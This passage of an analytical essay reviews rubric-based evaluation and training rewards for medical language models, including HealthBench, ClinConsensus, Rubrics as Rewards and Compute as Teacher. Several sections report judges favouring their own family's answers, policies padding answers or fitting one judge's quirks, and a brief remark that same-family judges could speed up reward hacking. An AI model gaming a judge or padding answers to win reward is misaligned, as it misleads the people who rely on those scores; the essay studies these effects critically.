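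No judge could reach 1.0, because when two physicians give opposite marks to the same pair, its mark can match only one of them. We should therefore compare 0.71 with the level of agreement among physicians. But even marks that match physicians' aren't reliable enough for every purpose, because the difference between two models can be smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as meeting the criteria.

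The test also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4.1 marks the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations. "Mentions fluid resuscitation" is probably easier to mark than a question about tone, but a criterion involving an unusual drug dose may be harder.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, gives a different reason to doubt that expert rubrics can be treated as the truth. It contains 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

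The eleven language models tested on ClinConsensus met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full benchmark, even with a stricter marker than the physicians. OpenAI likewise said that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the HealthBench examples, as HTN reported. Models may give better written advice than busy doctors do, or physicians may write briefly and leave out things that the reader can infer, while a 30-item list rewards an answer that spells everything out. The models met 60.2% of ClinConsensus's recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety, compared with 38.8% of the criteria about the particular case.

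An expert rubric is therefore good evidence of what physicians think an answer might usefully contain, but weaker evidence that an answer meeting more items is the one a physician would give or a patient would find most useful.

### A judge trained on physicians' marks

Zheng, Li and colleagues also tested whether training improves a judge's marking. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, independently marked answers from eleven models to 250 cases, giving 82,500 pairs of marks to compare. The balanced F1 between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers, and averaged 0.77. Many of the cases with low agreement involved plausible answers that only implied a treatment limit or an emergency threshold, so the physicians had to decide whether that was enough.

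These scores are higher than the 0.65 on HealthBench, but they aren't directly comparable with it. The criteria differ, checkers had reviewed each group's marks, and the Chinese study pooled all the criteria before calculating the score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 criterion marks from physicians. They compared it with the same model before training and with GPT-5.1:

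| Judge | Balanced F1 against first group | Balanced F1 against second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1 was too strict, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. A strict judge lowers every model's score without necessarily changing their ranking, but here the ranking changed too. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and the trained judge agreed on only two of the top three models and four of the top five.

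The trained judge agreed with each group of physicians more closely than the groups, on average, agreed with each other. It was tested on answers from models that were absent from its training data. However, physicians had marked all the models on the same 250 cases, so many of the test criteria had probably appeared in its training data, applied to other answers. The result therefore doesn't show how well the judge would mark answers against a new rubric.

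Results elsewhere in medicine are similarly uneven. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, but that reliability varied substantially between tasks.

### Testing self-preference where the right mark is known

A judge can agree fairly well with physicians and still treat some models' answers more leniently than others. Yes-or-no criteria might reduce self-preference bias, because they leave the judge less freedom than an overall impression does. Pombal and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with twelve models from five families, all released in 2025. Each model wrote answers and marked the answers of all twelve.

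The first test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". Since the correct mark is known, the researchers could count how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion. They then calculated

$$R(J)=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that judge } J \text{ passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that } J \text{ passes}}$$

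A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out other models from the judge's family, since the judge may favour them too. Dividing by the error rate on unrelated models prevents a judge that is lenient towards all models from looking biased towards itself.

Qwen3 235B passed 52 of its own 65 failures (80.0%) and 61.7% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 1.30. GPT-5 passed 7 of its own 32 failures (21.9%) and 14.9% of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio was higher, at 1.47, but with so few failures the 95% interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only the results for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant.

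General leniency was a bigger problem than self-preference here. Qwen3 235B marked most failed criteria as met, regardless of which model wrote the answer, yet 89% of its marks were correct because most answers followed the instructions. Developers who check only a judge's overall accuracy can miss that it rarely catches failures.

Self-preference looked far stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge had to predict whether a program would pass a particular test, which the researchers could check by running the program. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20.

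A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time on tests that both had failed. The ratios were lower but still between 5 and 12. This still doesn't show that the judge favours programs because they are its own, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when marking. Either cause inflates the score, but only the favouritism would disappear if the judge couldn't recognise its own style.

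Pombal and colleagues also found that, on IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when it marked each criterion separately. But when the judge saw the whole rubric and estimated the share of criteria met as a single number, the bias was about the same as with separate marks. All these judges had the rubric, so the comparison doesn't show how a holistic judge without criteria would behave. It suggests that splitting the verdict into yes-or-no marks isn't enough to remove self-preference.

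### Self-preference on HealthBench

No program can mark the HealthBench criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. They counted an error in an answer's favour when a judge either awarded points that the majority withheld or missed a fault that the majority found. They also measured how far each judge raised or lowered its own total score, after subtracting the judge's average deviation across all twelve models.

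| Judge | Favourable errors, own answers | Favourable errors, unrelated models | Ratio | Shift in own score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.22 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.19 |

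Self-preference is common but not universal. Of the twelve judges, six had ratios significantly above 1, four had ratios significantly below 1, and two showed no clear difference. The Gemma judges also tended to overrate the smallest Gemma model, while both Llama judges were stricter on Llama answers than on others.

GPT-5's result is the most convincing. Its ratio rose to 1.67 when the researchers removed the other OpenAI model from the reference panel, and remained at 1.38 when they compared it only with other high-scoring models. Several other results depended on which models were compared. When the comparison included only models of similar quality, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95.

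The reference is also less reliable than on IFEval, because a majority of models can be wrong. Some of GPT-5's apparent errors may be correct marks that the panel missed. But GPT-5 agreed with physicians no better than most of the panel did, so there is little reason to assume this explains the whole difference.

Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 marks from 400 conversations to find out which criteria make self-preference worse. The regression estimated how much the odds of a favourable error change when the judge marks its own answer. Negative criteria increased this effect by about 8%, which is small but statistically significant. Long criteria made no detectable difference.

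The effect was stronger for some themes than for criteria with no theme. It was about 1.5 times as large for complex responses, twice as large for emergency referrals and global health, and 6.5 times as large for communication suited to the user's expertise, though this last estimate is very uncertain (interval about 1.1 to 38). The researchers conclude that subjective topics are especially vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed, since criteria on the communication quality axis showed no more self-preference than those on accuracy.

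Answer length mattered more clearly than criterion length. Across the twelve judges, the ratio rose from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of their own answers to 1.10 for the longest. One plausible reason is that long answers are harder to check, so any existing bias can affect the marks more.

### Separate judges and panels

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models under test. This removes self-preference, but not a judge's other errors. The small Qwen3 4B, for example, raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, an unrelated model, by 7.1 points relative to its usual marking. If a leaderboard covers every major developer, no strong judge will be unrelated to all of them.

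A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one family. With a majority vote of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's answers on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The ratios for three of the other four members' answers also fell significantly. On IFEval, most ratios fell slightly, but no reduction was statistically significant.

GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so whenever the panel wrongly passed its programs, at least two other judges must have done so too. The remaining 4.18 therefore shows that some of GPT-5's mistakes were also hard for other models to spot. Pombal and colleagues found the same overlap elsewhere. On criteria that every model had failed, where "no" was always the right mark, the judges agreed more often than chance would predict. They tended to make the same errors, which voting can't correct, so checking some of the marks by hand remains useful even with a panel.

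A policy and a judge from the same model family could reinforce each other's errors over many training updates. Pombal and colleagues expect this to speed up reward hacking, but they tested only finished answers.

### HealthBench Professional and its length correction

OpenAI's later version, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. It also corrects the rubric scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

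$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c(\ell-2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score, $\ell$ the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 therefore cost 2.94 points out of 100, while an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points. The benchmark applies the correction to each answer before averaging and clips only the final mean, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

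The correction can change which model comes first. In the KMed-31B tests, with reasoning modes switched off, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 67.9 to 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 62.4 to 59.1. These deductions imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. The same report applied a steeper penalty, 7.84 points per 1,000 characters, to the Hard subset of the original HealthBench.

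These results show that rubric scores can depend heavily on length, but they don't show how much of the extra credit was undeserved. Like the AlpacaEval correction, this correction treats useful detail and padding alike. It is also cruder, because it deducts the same amount per character from every model's score.

*MDIA* (2026) criticises the correction on similar grounds. The paper presents a medical system that competes with OpenAI's, so its authors have an interest in the outcome, but they support their objection with a test. When they instructed their system to write shorter answers, its score rose with GPT-5.4 as the judge and fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also note that OpenAI published no confidence intervals, individual answers or transcripts of the marking, which makes the reported scores hard to check. They propose leaving references and appendices out of the character count, and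 asking clinicians to rate answers of different lengths to find where extra detail stops helping.

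## Rubrics as Rewards: rubric rewards against 1-to-10 scoring

HealthBench grades finished answers with rubrics. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment that used rubrics as training rewards. They trained copies of one model, some with rubric-based rewards and others with plain 1-to-10 scores, and compared the results. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

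### The questions and their criteria

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, as the policy and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question for GRPO to compare.

The medical questions average 45 words, and half are about diagnosis. *ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training medical models from clinicians' preferences, criticises this set as mainly exam-style questions with no grounding in physicians' real-world expertise. That seems fair, but the exam style also makes a gain on HealthBench more impressive, since the policy had to apply what it learned from exam questions to conversations with patients and clinicians.

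GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the science ones. Each model received the question, a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, so most were close to the minimum. The instructions include example criteria for a question about ureteric stones (kidney stones stuck in the tube to the bladder). An essential criterion is naming a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test. An important one is explaining that the scan detects stones of different sizes and compositions, and an optional one is ending with a statement such as "The final answer is (B)".

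Explicit aggregation gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In the medical set, essential criteria therefore carry about 42% of the total weight, important ones 33%, pitfalls 16% and optional ones 9%.

The wording of the pitfall criteria may have led to wrong scores. The paper's example, "The response avoids misinformation", credits an answer for avoiding the error. But the instructions to the rubric writers required a different wording, such as "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer". Suppose a rubric has one criterion from each category, for a total weight of 2.9. If an answer gets everything right, including (B), a judge that reads the pitfall literally would withhold its 0.9, and the answer would score 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, instead of 1. An answer that left out (B) would get the 0.9. If this wording reached the judge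 during training, explicit aggregation sometimes rewarded the fault it was meant to discourage. Implicit aggregation would probably be less affected, because the judge can see from the label "pitfall" that the item describes something bad.

### Five rewards for the same policy

Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards: a direct score, a score against a reference, a generic rubric, and a prompt-specific rubric with either explicit or implicit aggregation. Unlike the direct prompt, the prompt for scoring against a reference also mentions accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness. For every question, the generic rubric gives equal weight to whether the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice.

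The generic rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it. This is plausible, since "contains correct information" is little help to a judge model that can't supply the right dose of bicarbonate itself. However, only the generic rubric rewarded concision on every question. In the prompt-specific rubrics, concision was an optional item with the lowest weight, which the writer could include if brevity seemed valuable.

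The prompt-specific rubric with implicit aggregation gave the best results. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For example, a relative gain of 31% would raise a HealthBench score of 25% to about 33%.

GPQA-Diamond is the more neutral of the two tests, because its questions have known answers and it uses no rubric, but the gain is small and may not be robust. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (unrelated to Soumik's paper of the same main title), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeated the implicit method on the same training sets with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, and five judges. As in the original experiment, they tested each policy ten times with the answer options in different orders. Accuracy was 37.0% before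 training and ranged from 36.1% to 38.4% afterward, depending on the judge. This suggests that rubric training has little effect on multiple-choice accuracy, but it isn't a replication of the 7% figure, because they didn't train a policy with direct scores.

### How much comes from the reference and how much from the rubric

Unlike a direct score, a rubric written from a reference answer adds information about what a good answer contains and breaks that information into criteria. An ablation, which removes or swaps parts of a method to see what each contributes, can help separate these two effects. For their ablation, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

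| Training method | Written criteria | Reference answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | None | Used as the text to imitate | 20.4% |
| Direct 1-to-10 score | None | None | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 score against a reference | None | Shown to the judge | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | Yes | None | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model | Yes | Shown to the rubric writer | 35.9% |
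| Rubric written by physicians | Yes | None | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%, a gain of 7.8 points. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. By this count, the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the 12-point improvement over direct scoring.

The 12-point gap splits differently if the rubric is added first. A rubric written without a reference adds 8.1 points to direct scoring, and showing the rubric's writer a reference adds 3.9 more. So either a reference or a rubric adds about 8 points alone, but only about 4 on top of the other. The two overlap because both show the judge what a good answer to that question looks like. For developers who already have reference answers, the better comparison is with scoring against a reference, because the 12-point gap greatly overstates what a rubric would add.

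Some of the rubric's 8 points might come from the model that wrote it, since a writer that knows more medicine than the judge passes on some of that knowledge in the criteria. To see how much the writer matters, Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on rubrics that six different models wrote without references:

| Rubric writer, no reference | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
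| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so its rubrics didn't draw on a model more knowledgeable than the judge. They still led to a score 8.8 points above direct scoring. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, raised the score by 8 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having criteria for each question, which is encouraging for self-proposed rubrics.

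These numbers don't support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference. The difference in the ablation table is 0.3 points (32.0% against 31.7%), and rubrics from Qwen-32B-Instruct led to a slightly lower score than the reference did. On their own sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, Liu, Harrington and colleagues found 95% intervals of about 2 points either way. Those intervals cover only the choice of test questions, and repeating the training would add more variation. A rubric without a reference did about as well as a reference without a rubric, which is still useful because many questions have no reference answer.

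The 1.1-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is also too small to rank them. Physicians wrote the test criteria too, which might have favored their rubrics. One explanation for the small difference is that the model had expert help, because clinicians had vetted the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial when models write rubrics. But GPT-4o came within 0.6 points of the physicians' rubrics without a reference, so how much guidance a model needs appears to depend on the model.

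Imitating expert answers produced the lowest score in the table. This fits the ClinConsensus result, in which physicians' own answers met only about a third of the criteria.

### The best rubric reward is still an overall score

All three rubric rows in the ablation table use implicit aggregation, so the judge gave an overall rating in each. The ablation therefore shows that an overall rating works better when the judge can see criteria written for the question, but not that adding up yes-or-no marks works better than an overall rating. If anything, the main experiment suggests that adding up marks works worse, since the explicit version came second to the implicit one.

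Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune and can be brittle, but they value the transparency of explicit aggregation and leave the choice to developers. The conflicting wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed to the weaker result. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that both versions helped little. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, explicit aggregation gave higher raw scores but answers about twice as long.

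### Telling good answers from damaged ones

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics improve a judge's scoring without any training. They took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a damaged version of each answer, meant to be worse but still believable. The damaged version might leave out a dose or a safety warning, replace step-by-step instructions with vague advice, add outdated information or take a more dismissive tone. People then checked that every damaged answer was worse.

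Judges of several sizes rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. A judge was correct if it scored the approved answer higher. The rubric improved accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained most. Without a rubric, a small judge might rate a fluent answer 8 whether or not it includes the dose, but a criterion that names the dose makes its absence easy to notice.

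Rubrics written from reference answers did best, while rubrics written without them still beat direct scoring. The experiment's design may explain part of the first result. The reference was probably the same approved answer that the judge later had to prefer. If so, the rubric partly listed what that answer contained, and a damaged copy missing a listed item would lose by construction. Rubrics written without a reference don't have this problem, so their smaller advantage is more convincing.

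The test also doesn't show whether a rubric protects against verbosity bias, because the researchers didn't match the two answers for length. Some kinds of damage remove text and others add it. When the damage is a missing warning, a judge that prefers longer answers will choose correctly. Since a language model was instructed to write all the damaged answers, their flaws may also be easier to catch than the mistakes a policy makes during training.

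### The same comparison with other judges

Rubrics had a less consistent advantage over direct scoring in training. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the comparison with four judges. They label the results "judge accuracy" in the appendix but discuss them as scores of the trained policies.

| Judge used in training | Rubric, implicit aggregation | Direct score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
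| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

The rubric did better every time, but the difference is negligible with the 14B judge and small enough to be noise with the 32B judge. The smallest judge gained most, as in the test with damaged answers, yet it also led to a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges, which is hard to explain by size. Rubrics as Rewards says that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the scores here span 2.9 points with a rubric and 3.4 without, which is hardly a difference. For GPT-4o-mini, the relative gain is about 10%, well below the headline 31%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

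The choice of judge can matter about as much as the choice of reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used the same medical rubrics with five different judges and got HealthBench scores from 29.6% to 33.9%. That 4.3-point range is about as large as the gain from turning a reference into a rubric in the ablation, though the policies and test sets differ. They found that judges varied widely in how strictly they applied the same clear criterion. One rubric required an answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. An answer that argued for overriding the refusal got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

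Rubrics as Rewards also reports one comparison in which the rubric made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the better of two answers, and its choices served as the reward. Going by the prompts printed in the paper, the policy scored 17.2% when the judge saw the rubric and 24.6% when it didn't, compared with 26.6% before any training. This is a single unusual set-up, but it suggests that a judge can misuse a good rubric.

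### A rubric-based test, marked by the same judge

Part of the 12-point gap may reflect a closer match between the rubric reward and the test, because HealthBench also scores answers by how many criteria they meet. A policy that has learned to satisfy one checklist has an advantage on another, whether or not readers would prefer its answers. In the ablation, the training and test questions also came from the same collection. The direct-scoring policy was rewarded for whatever the judge considered good overall, so it had less opportunity to learn what HealthBench measures. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

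GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge in both training and testing. A policy may learn to write answers that this particular judge scores highly, and its score would then overstate its quality. Liu, Harrington and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 started with a nearly identical score but fell by only 0.7 points. In the Scale AI experiment, all the rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, so the direct-scoring policy should have benefited too, though perhaps not equally. A second judge would have shown how much of the gap between it and the rubric-trained policy remained.

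The policy's small size is another limitation. A 7-billion-parameter model often leaves out basic points, and a checklist is good at teaching it to include them. A stronger model may already meet most of the criteria, and a rubric of seven or eight items may not cover its remaining faults.

### Answer length

Gunjal and colleagues criticise reward models trained on preferences for picking up on superficial features such as length and formatting. But the paper and its appendices don't report the length of the trained policies' answers or test the effect of formatting, so the experiment can't show that rubrics solve this problem.

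The repeat with Qwen3-4B-Base suggests that length deserved a check. Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured the answers of their rubric-trained policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, or roughly 4,000 characters:

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Average characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6% | 1,610 | 4.2% |
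| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.7% | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.8% | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 31.4% | 1,815 | 0.2% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the judge from the original experiment, answers became 2.4 times as long. (The paper's text gives a lower average after training, 2,930 characters.) With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, nearly every answer reached 4,000 characters and the score fell below the untrained model's. The length limit probably explains much of that fall. On a larger test that allowed up to 8,192 tokens, the same policy scored 32.2%, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model.

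Penalising length during training brought the average down to 1,815 characters without lowering the score, which suggests that much of the extra text was padding. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the limit cut off many of the longer answers and may have lowered their scores. But the penalised policy's answers were only slightly longer than the untrained model's and scored 4.8 points higher, so the benefit of rubric training in this case didn't depend on doubling the length.

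Every trained policy in the table was trained with a rubric. Without answer lengths for a policy trained on direct scores, we can't tell whether the rubric limited the growth in length, added to it or made no difference.

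## Compute as Teacher: rubrics a model writes from its own answers

Rubrics as Rewards took its rubrics from physicians or from models other than the policy. In Compute as Teacher, the model being trained writes the rubrics, and the only outside help comes from GPT-4o, which judges the answers. Jayalath and colleagues developed the method at Meta and published the paper in September 2025, then revised it in May 2026.

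If this works, developers could train models on health questions without paying physicians for rubrics or reference answers. The worry is that a model can't write a rubric that covers facts it hasn't learned.

### From eight rollouts to a reward

Training on one question takes five steps:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads all eight and merges them into a single answer, the pseudo-reference.
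3. The frozen copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the pseudo-reference.
4. GPT-4o marks every rollout on every criterion, one criterion at a time.
5. Each rollout receives the share of criteria it met as its reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

All criteria have equal weight. In the hypertension example, the rollout with the unfounded diagnosis meets four of the five criteria, so its reward is 0.8. Its advantage also depends on the rewards of the other seven rollouts. Suppose one of them scores 1.0, four score 0.8 and two score 0.6. The group's mean is then 0.775 and the rollout's advantage is about +0.21, so the update makes it slightly more likely despite the diagnosis.

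The merging prompt instructs the frozen copy to reconcile differences, keep all key insights and produce something not much longer than the originals. The rubric prompt calls for specific criteria that make a high score very hard to reach. Difficulty is useful because a criterion that every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, gives no learning signal, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out.

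The prompts for merging, rubric writing and marking all leave out the user's question. Jayalath and colleagues omitted it from the merging prompt so that the frozen copy would work from the rollouts instead of writing a ninth answer. They report that adding it made almost no difference (0.004), but they tested this with Gemma 3 4B on maths problems, where the rollouts usually make the question obvious. The omission could matter more with health advice. For example, if all eight rollouts overlook that the user is pregnant, the later steps cannot take it into account.

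### A rubric for a stroke patient's notes

One of the rubrics that Jayalath and colleagues print shows how errors can get into the criteria. A clinician dictates details about a 71-year-old man with weakness on his left side and asks for a formal admission note. A scan shows a stroke in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery. The man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has high cholesterol. Qwen 3 4B wrote these criteria, shortened here:

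| The note should include | Details the clinician never gave |
|---|---|
| Vital signs, neurological examination, general appearance, laboratory results and imaging | Sensation, reflexes, general appearance, INR (a clotting measure) |
| Medications: warfarin and a statin | The statin |
| Social history: no tobacco or alcohol, no recent travel or exposure | Travel and exposure |
| No chest pain, breathlessness or fainting; no diabetes or hypertension; no recent falls or head injury | All of these |
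| Assessment: stroke, possible inflammation or clotting disorder, family history of stroke | None |
| Age, gender, admission date and main diagnosis | The admission date |

A rollout can therefore earn credit for recording that the patient has no chest pain, although the clinician never mentioned it. It can also earn credit for ruling out hypertension in a man whose blood pressure is 148/90. A rollout that honestly leaves these details blank, or tells the clinician to fill them in, would lose marks. The clinician also asked for a plan, but none of the six criteria requires one.

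The invented findings probably came from the rollouts. If a few rollouts filled gaps in the dictation with plausible negative findings, a model prompted to merge all key insights would tend to keep them. Neither the rubric writer, which can't see the dictation, nor the judge could tell them apart from real findings. This example shows that specific, easily checked criteria can still reward the wrong thing, though one example can't show how often this happens.

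### Scores on HealthBench

Jayalath and colleagues trained three small open models: Gemma 3 4B from Google, Qwen 3 4B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. They held out 500 HealthBench conversations for testing and used the rest for training and validation. GPT-4o marked the test answers against the physicians' criteria.

"Compute as Teacher" compared the self-proposed rubric with two other rewards. One used the physicians' rubrics that come with HealthBench. In the other, called model-as-judge, GPT-4o decided whether a rollout was equivalent to the pseudo-reference.

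| Policy | Before training | Self-proposed rubric | Physicians' rubric | Equivalence to pseudo-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Self-proposed rubrics raised all three scores, by 8, 4 and 9 points out of 100. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 30%, comes from Llama, which started lowest. For Qwen, the relative gain is about 10%.

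The self-proposed rubrics did 4 points better than the physicians' rubrics with Gemma, equally well with Qwen and 2 points worse with Llama. They beat the equivalence reward with all three models, by 4, 3 and 20 points respectively.

### What merging the rollouts adds

In an ablation, Jayalath and colleagues found that the frozen copy wrote better rubrics from the pseudo-reference than from the question alone, even though the pseudo-reference contains no information from outside the model. The rubrics led to scores of 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. Gunjal and colleagues saw a gain of almost the same size, 3.9 points, when they showed their rubric writer a reference answer from outside.

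The probable reason is that eight rollouts together contain more of what the model knows than any one of them. One rollout might mention salt, another exercise and another home blood pressure readings. The merged answer can include all three, and each can become a criterion that only some rollouts meet.

Merging also helps without any training. In the first version of the paper, merged answers scored up to about 12% higher (relative) on HealthBench than single answers. They also beat several methods of picking the best of the eight rollouts. Most of the gain came from the first four rollouts. Some of the gain may reflect coverage more than judgment, since HealthBench gives credit for each useful item in an answer and merged answers tend to include more items.

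Maths is a cleaner test because the right answer is known. The merged answer disagreed with the majority of rollouts on 14% of maths questions, and on about 1% it was correct even though every rollout was wrong. For health advice, we have no comparable count of how many errors merging fixes and how many it passes on.

After training, a single answer from each policy scored higher on HealthBench than the merged answers of the untrained model. The conference abstract reports that using the trained policy also takes nine times less compute, which is consistent with generating one answer instead of eight rollouts and a merge.

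Jayalath and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to imitate the pseudo-references directly, and the rubric reward did better for every model. The comparison is useful because both methods start from pseudo-references, but it doesn't isolate the rubric's effect. Fine-tuning used a fixed set of pseudo-references from the models before this training, while the rubric method generated new ones as the policy improved.

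The improvement eventually stops. Merging rollouts from the trained policies gave a result barely better than a single rollout, because the rollouts had become too similar to correct one another. "Compute as Teacher" also acknowledges that merging may fail if the starting model is weak or knows nothing about the subject.

### The equivalence baseline

In the model-as-judge baseline, GPT-4o receives a rollout and the pseudo-reference, which the prompt labels the ground truth, and decides whether the two are equivalent in meaning. Its instructions are to be as strict as possible and to end with yes or no. A yes earns 1 and a no earns 0, whereas Gunjal and colleagues used 1-to-10 scoring.

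This works for maths, where two expressions either have the same value or don't. Two good answers about hypertension will almost never be equivalent in this sense. One may mention alcohol and the other sleep, and a strict judge could reasonably answer no to both, in which case an excellent answer would earn the same reward as a dangerous one.

If the judge rejects all eight rollouts, every advantage is zero and the question gives GRPO no training signal. If each rollout independently has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail on about 66% of questions. If the chance of passing is 2%, all eight fail on about 85%. A five-item rubric allows six scores, so eight-way ties are much rarer.

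This may explain why the baseline did so badly, but Jayalath and colleagues don't test the explanation, which would require counting how often the judge answered yes. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers some indirect support. Across GRPO checkpoints, the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). Weak models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that the missing signal caused the poor performance.

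A missing signal also can't fully explain Llama's result. With nothing to learn from, Llama should have stayed near 0.29, but it fell to 0.18, so something must have actively made it worse.

The length penalty is one candidate. In HealthBench training, Jayalath and colleagues applied a penalty of −1 to any answer longer than 750 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 characters. Suppose the judge rejects all eight rollouts and one of them is over the limit. The rewards are seven zeros and a −1, which gives the seven short answers an advantage of +0.38 and the long one −2.65. The policy then learns only to avoid long answers. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the general problem that GRPO can reinforce a failed answer because it is less bad than the rest of its group. Enough such updates could produce answers too short to meet many of the physicians' criteria.

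Another possibility is that a few mistaken approvals have a large effect on training. If the judge passes one rollout in eight, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, even if the verdict is arbitrary.

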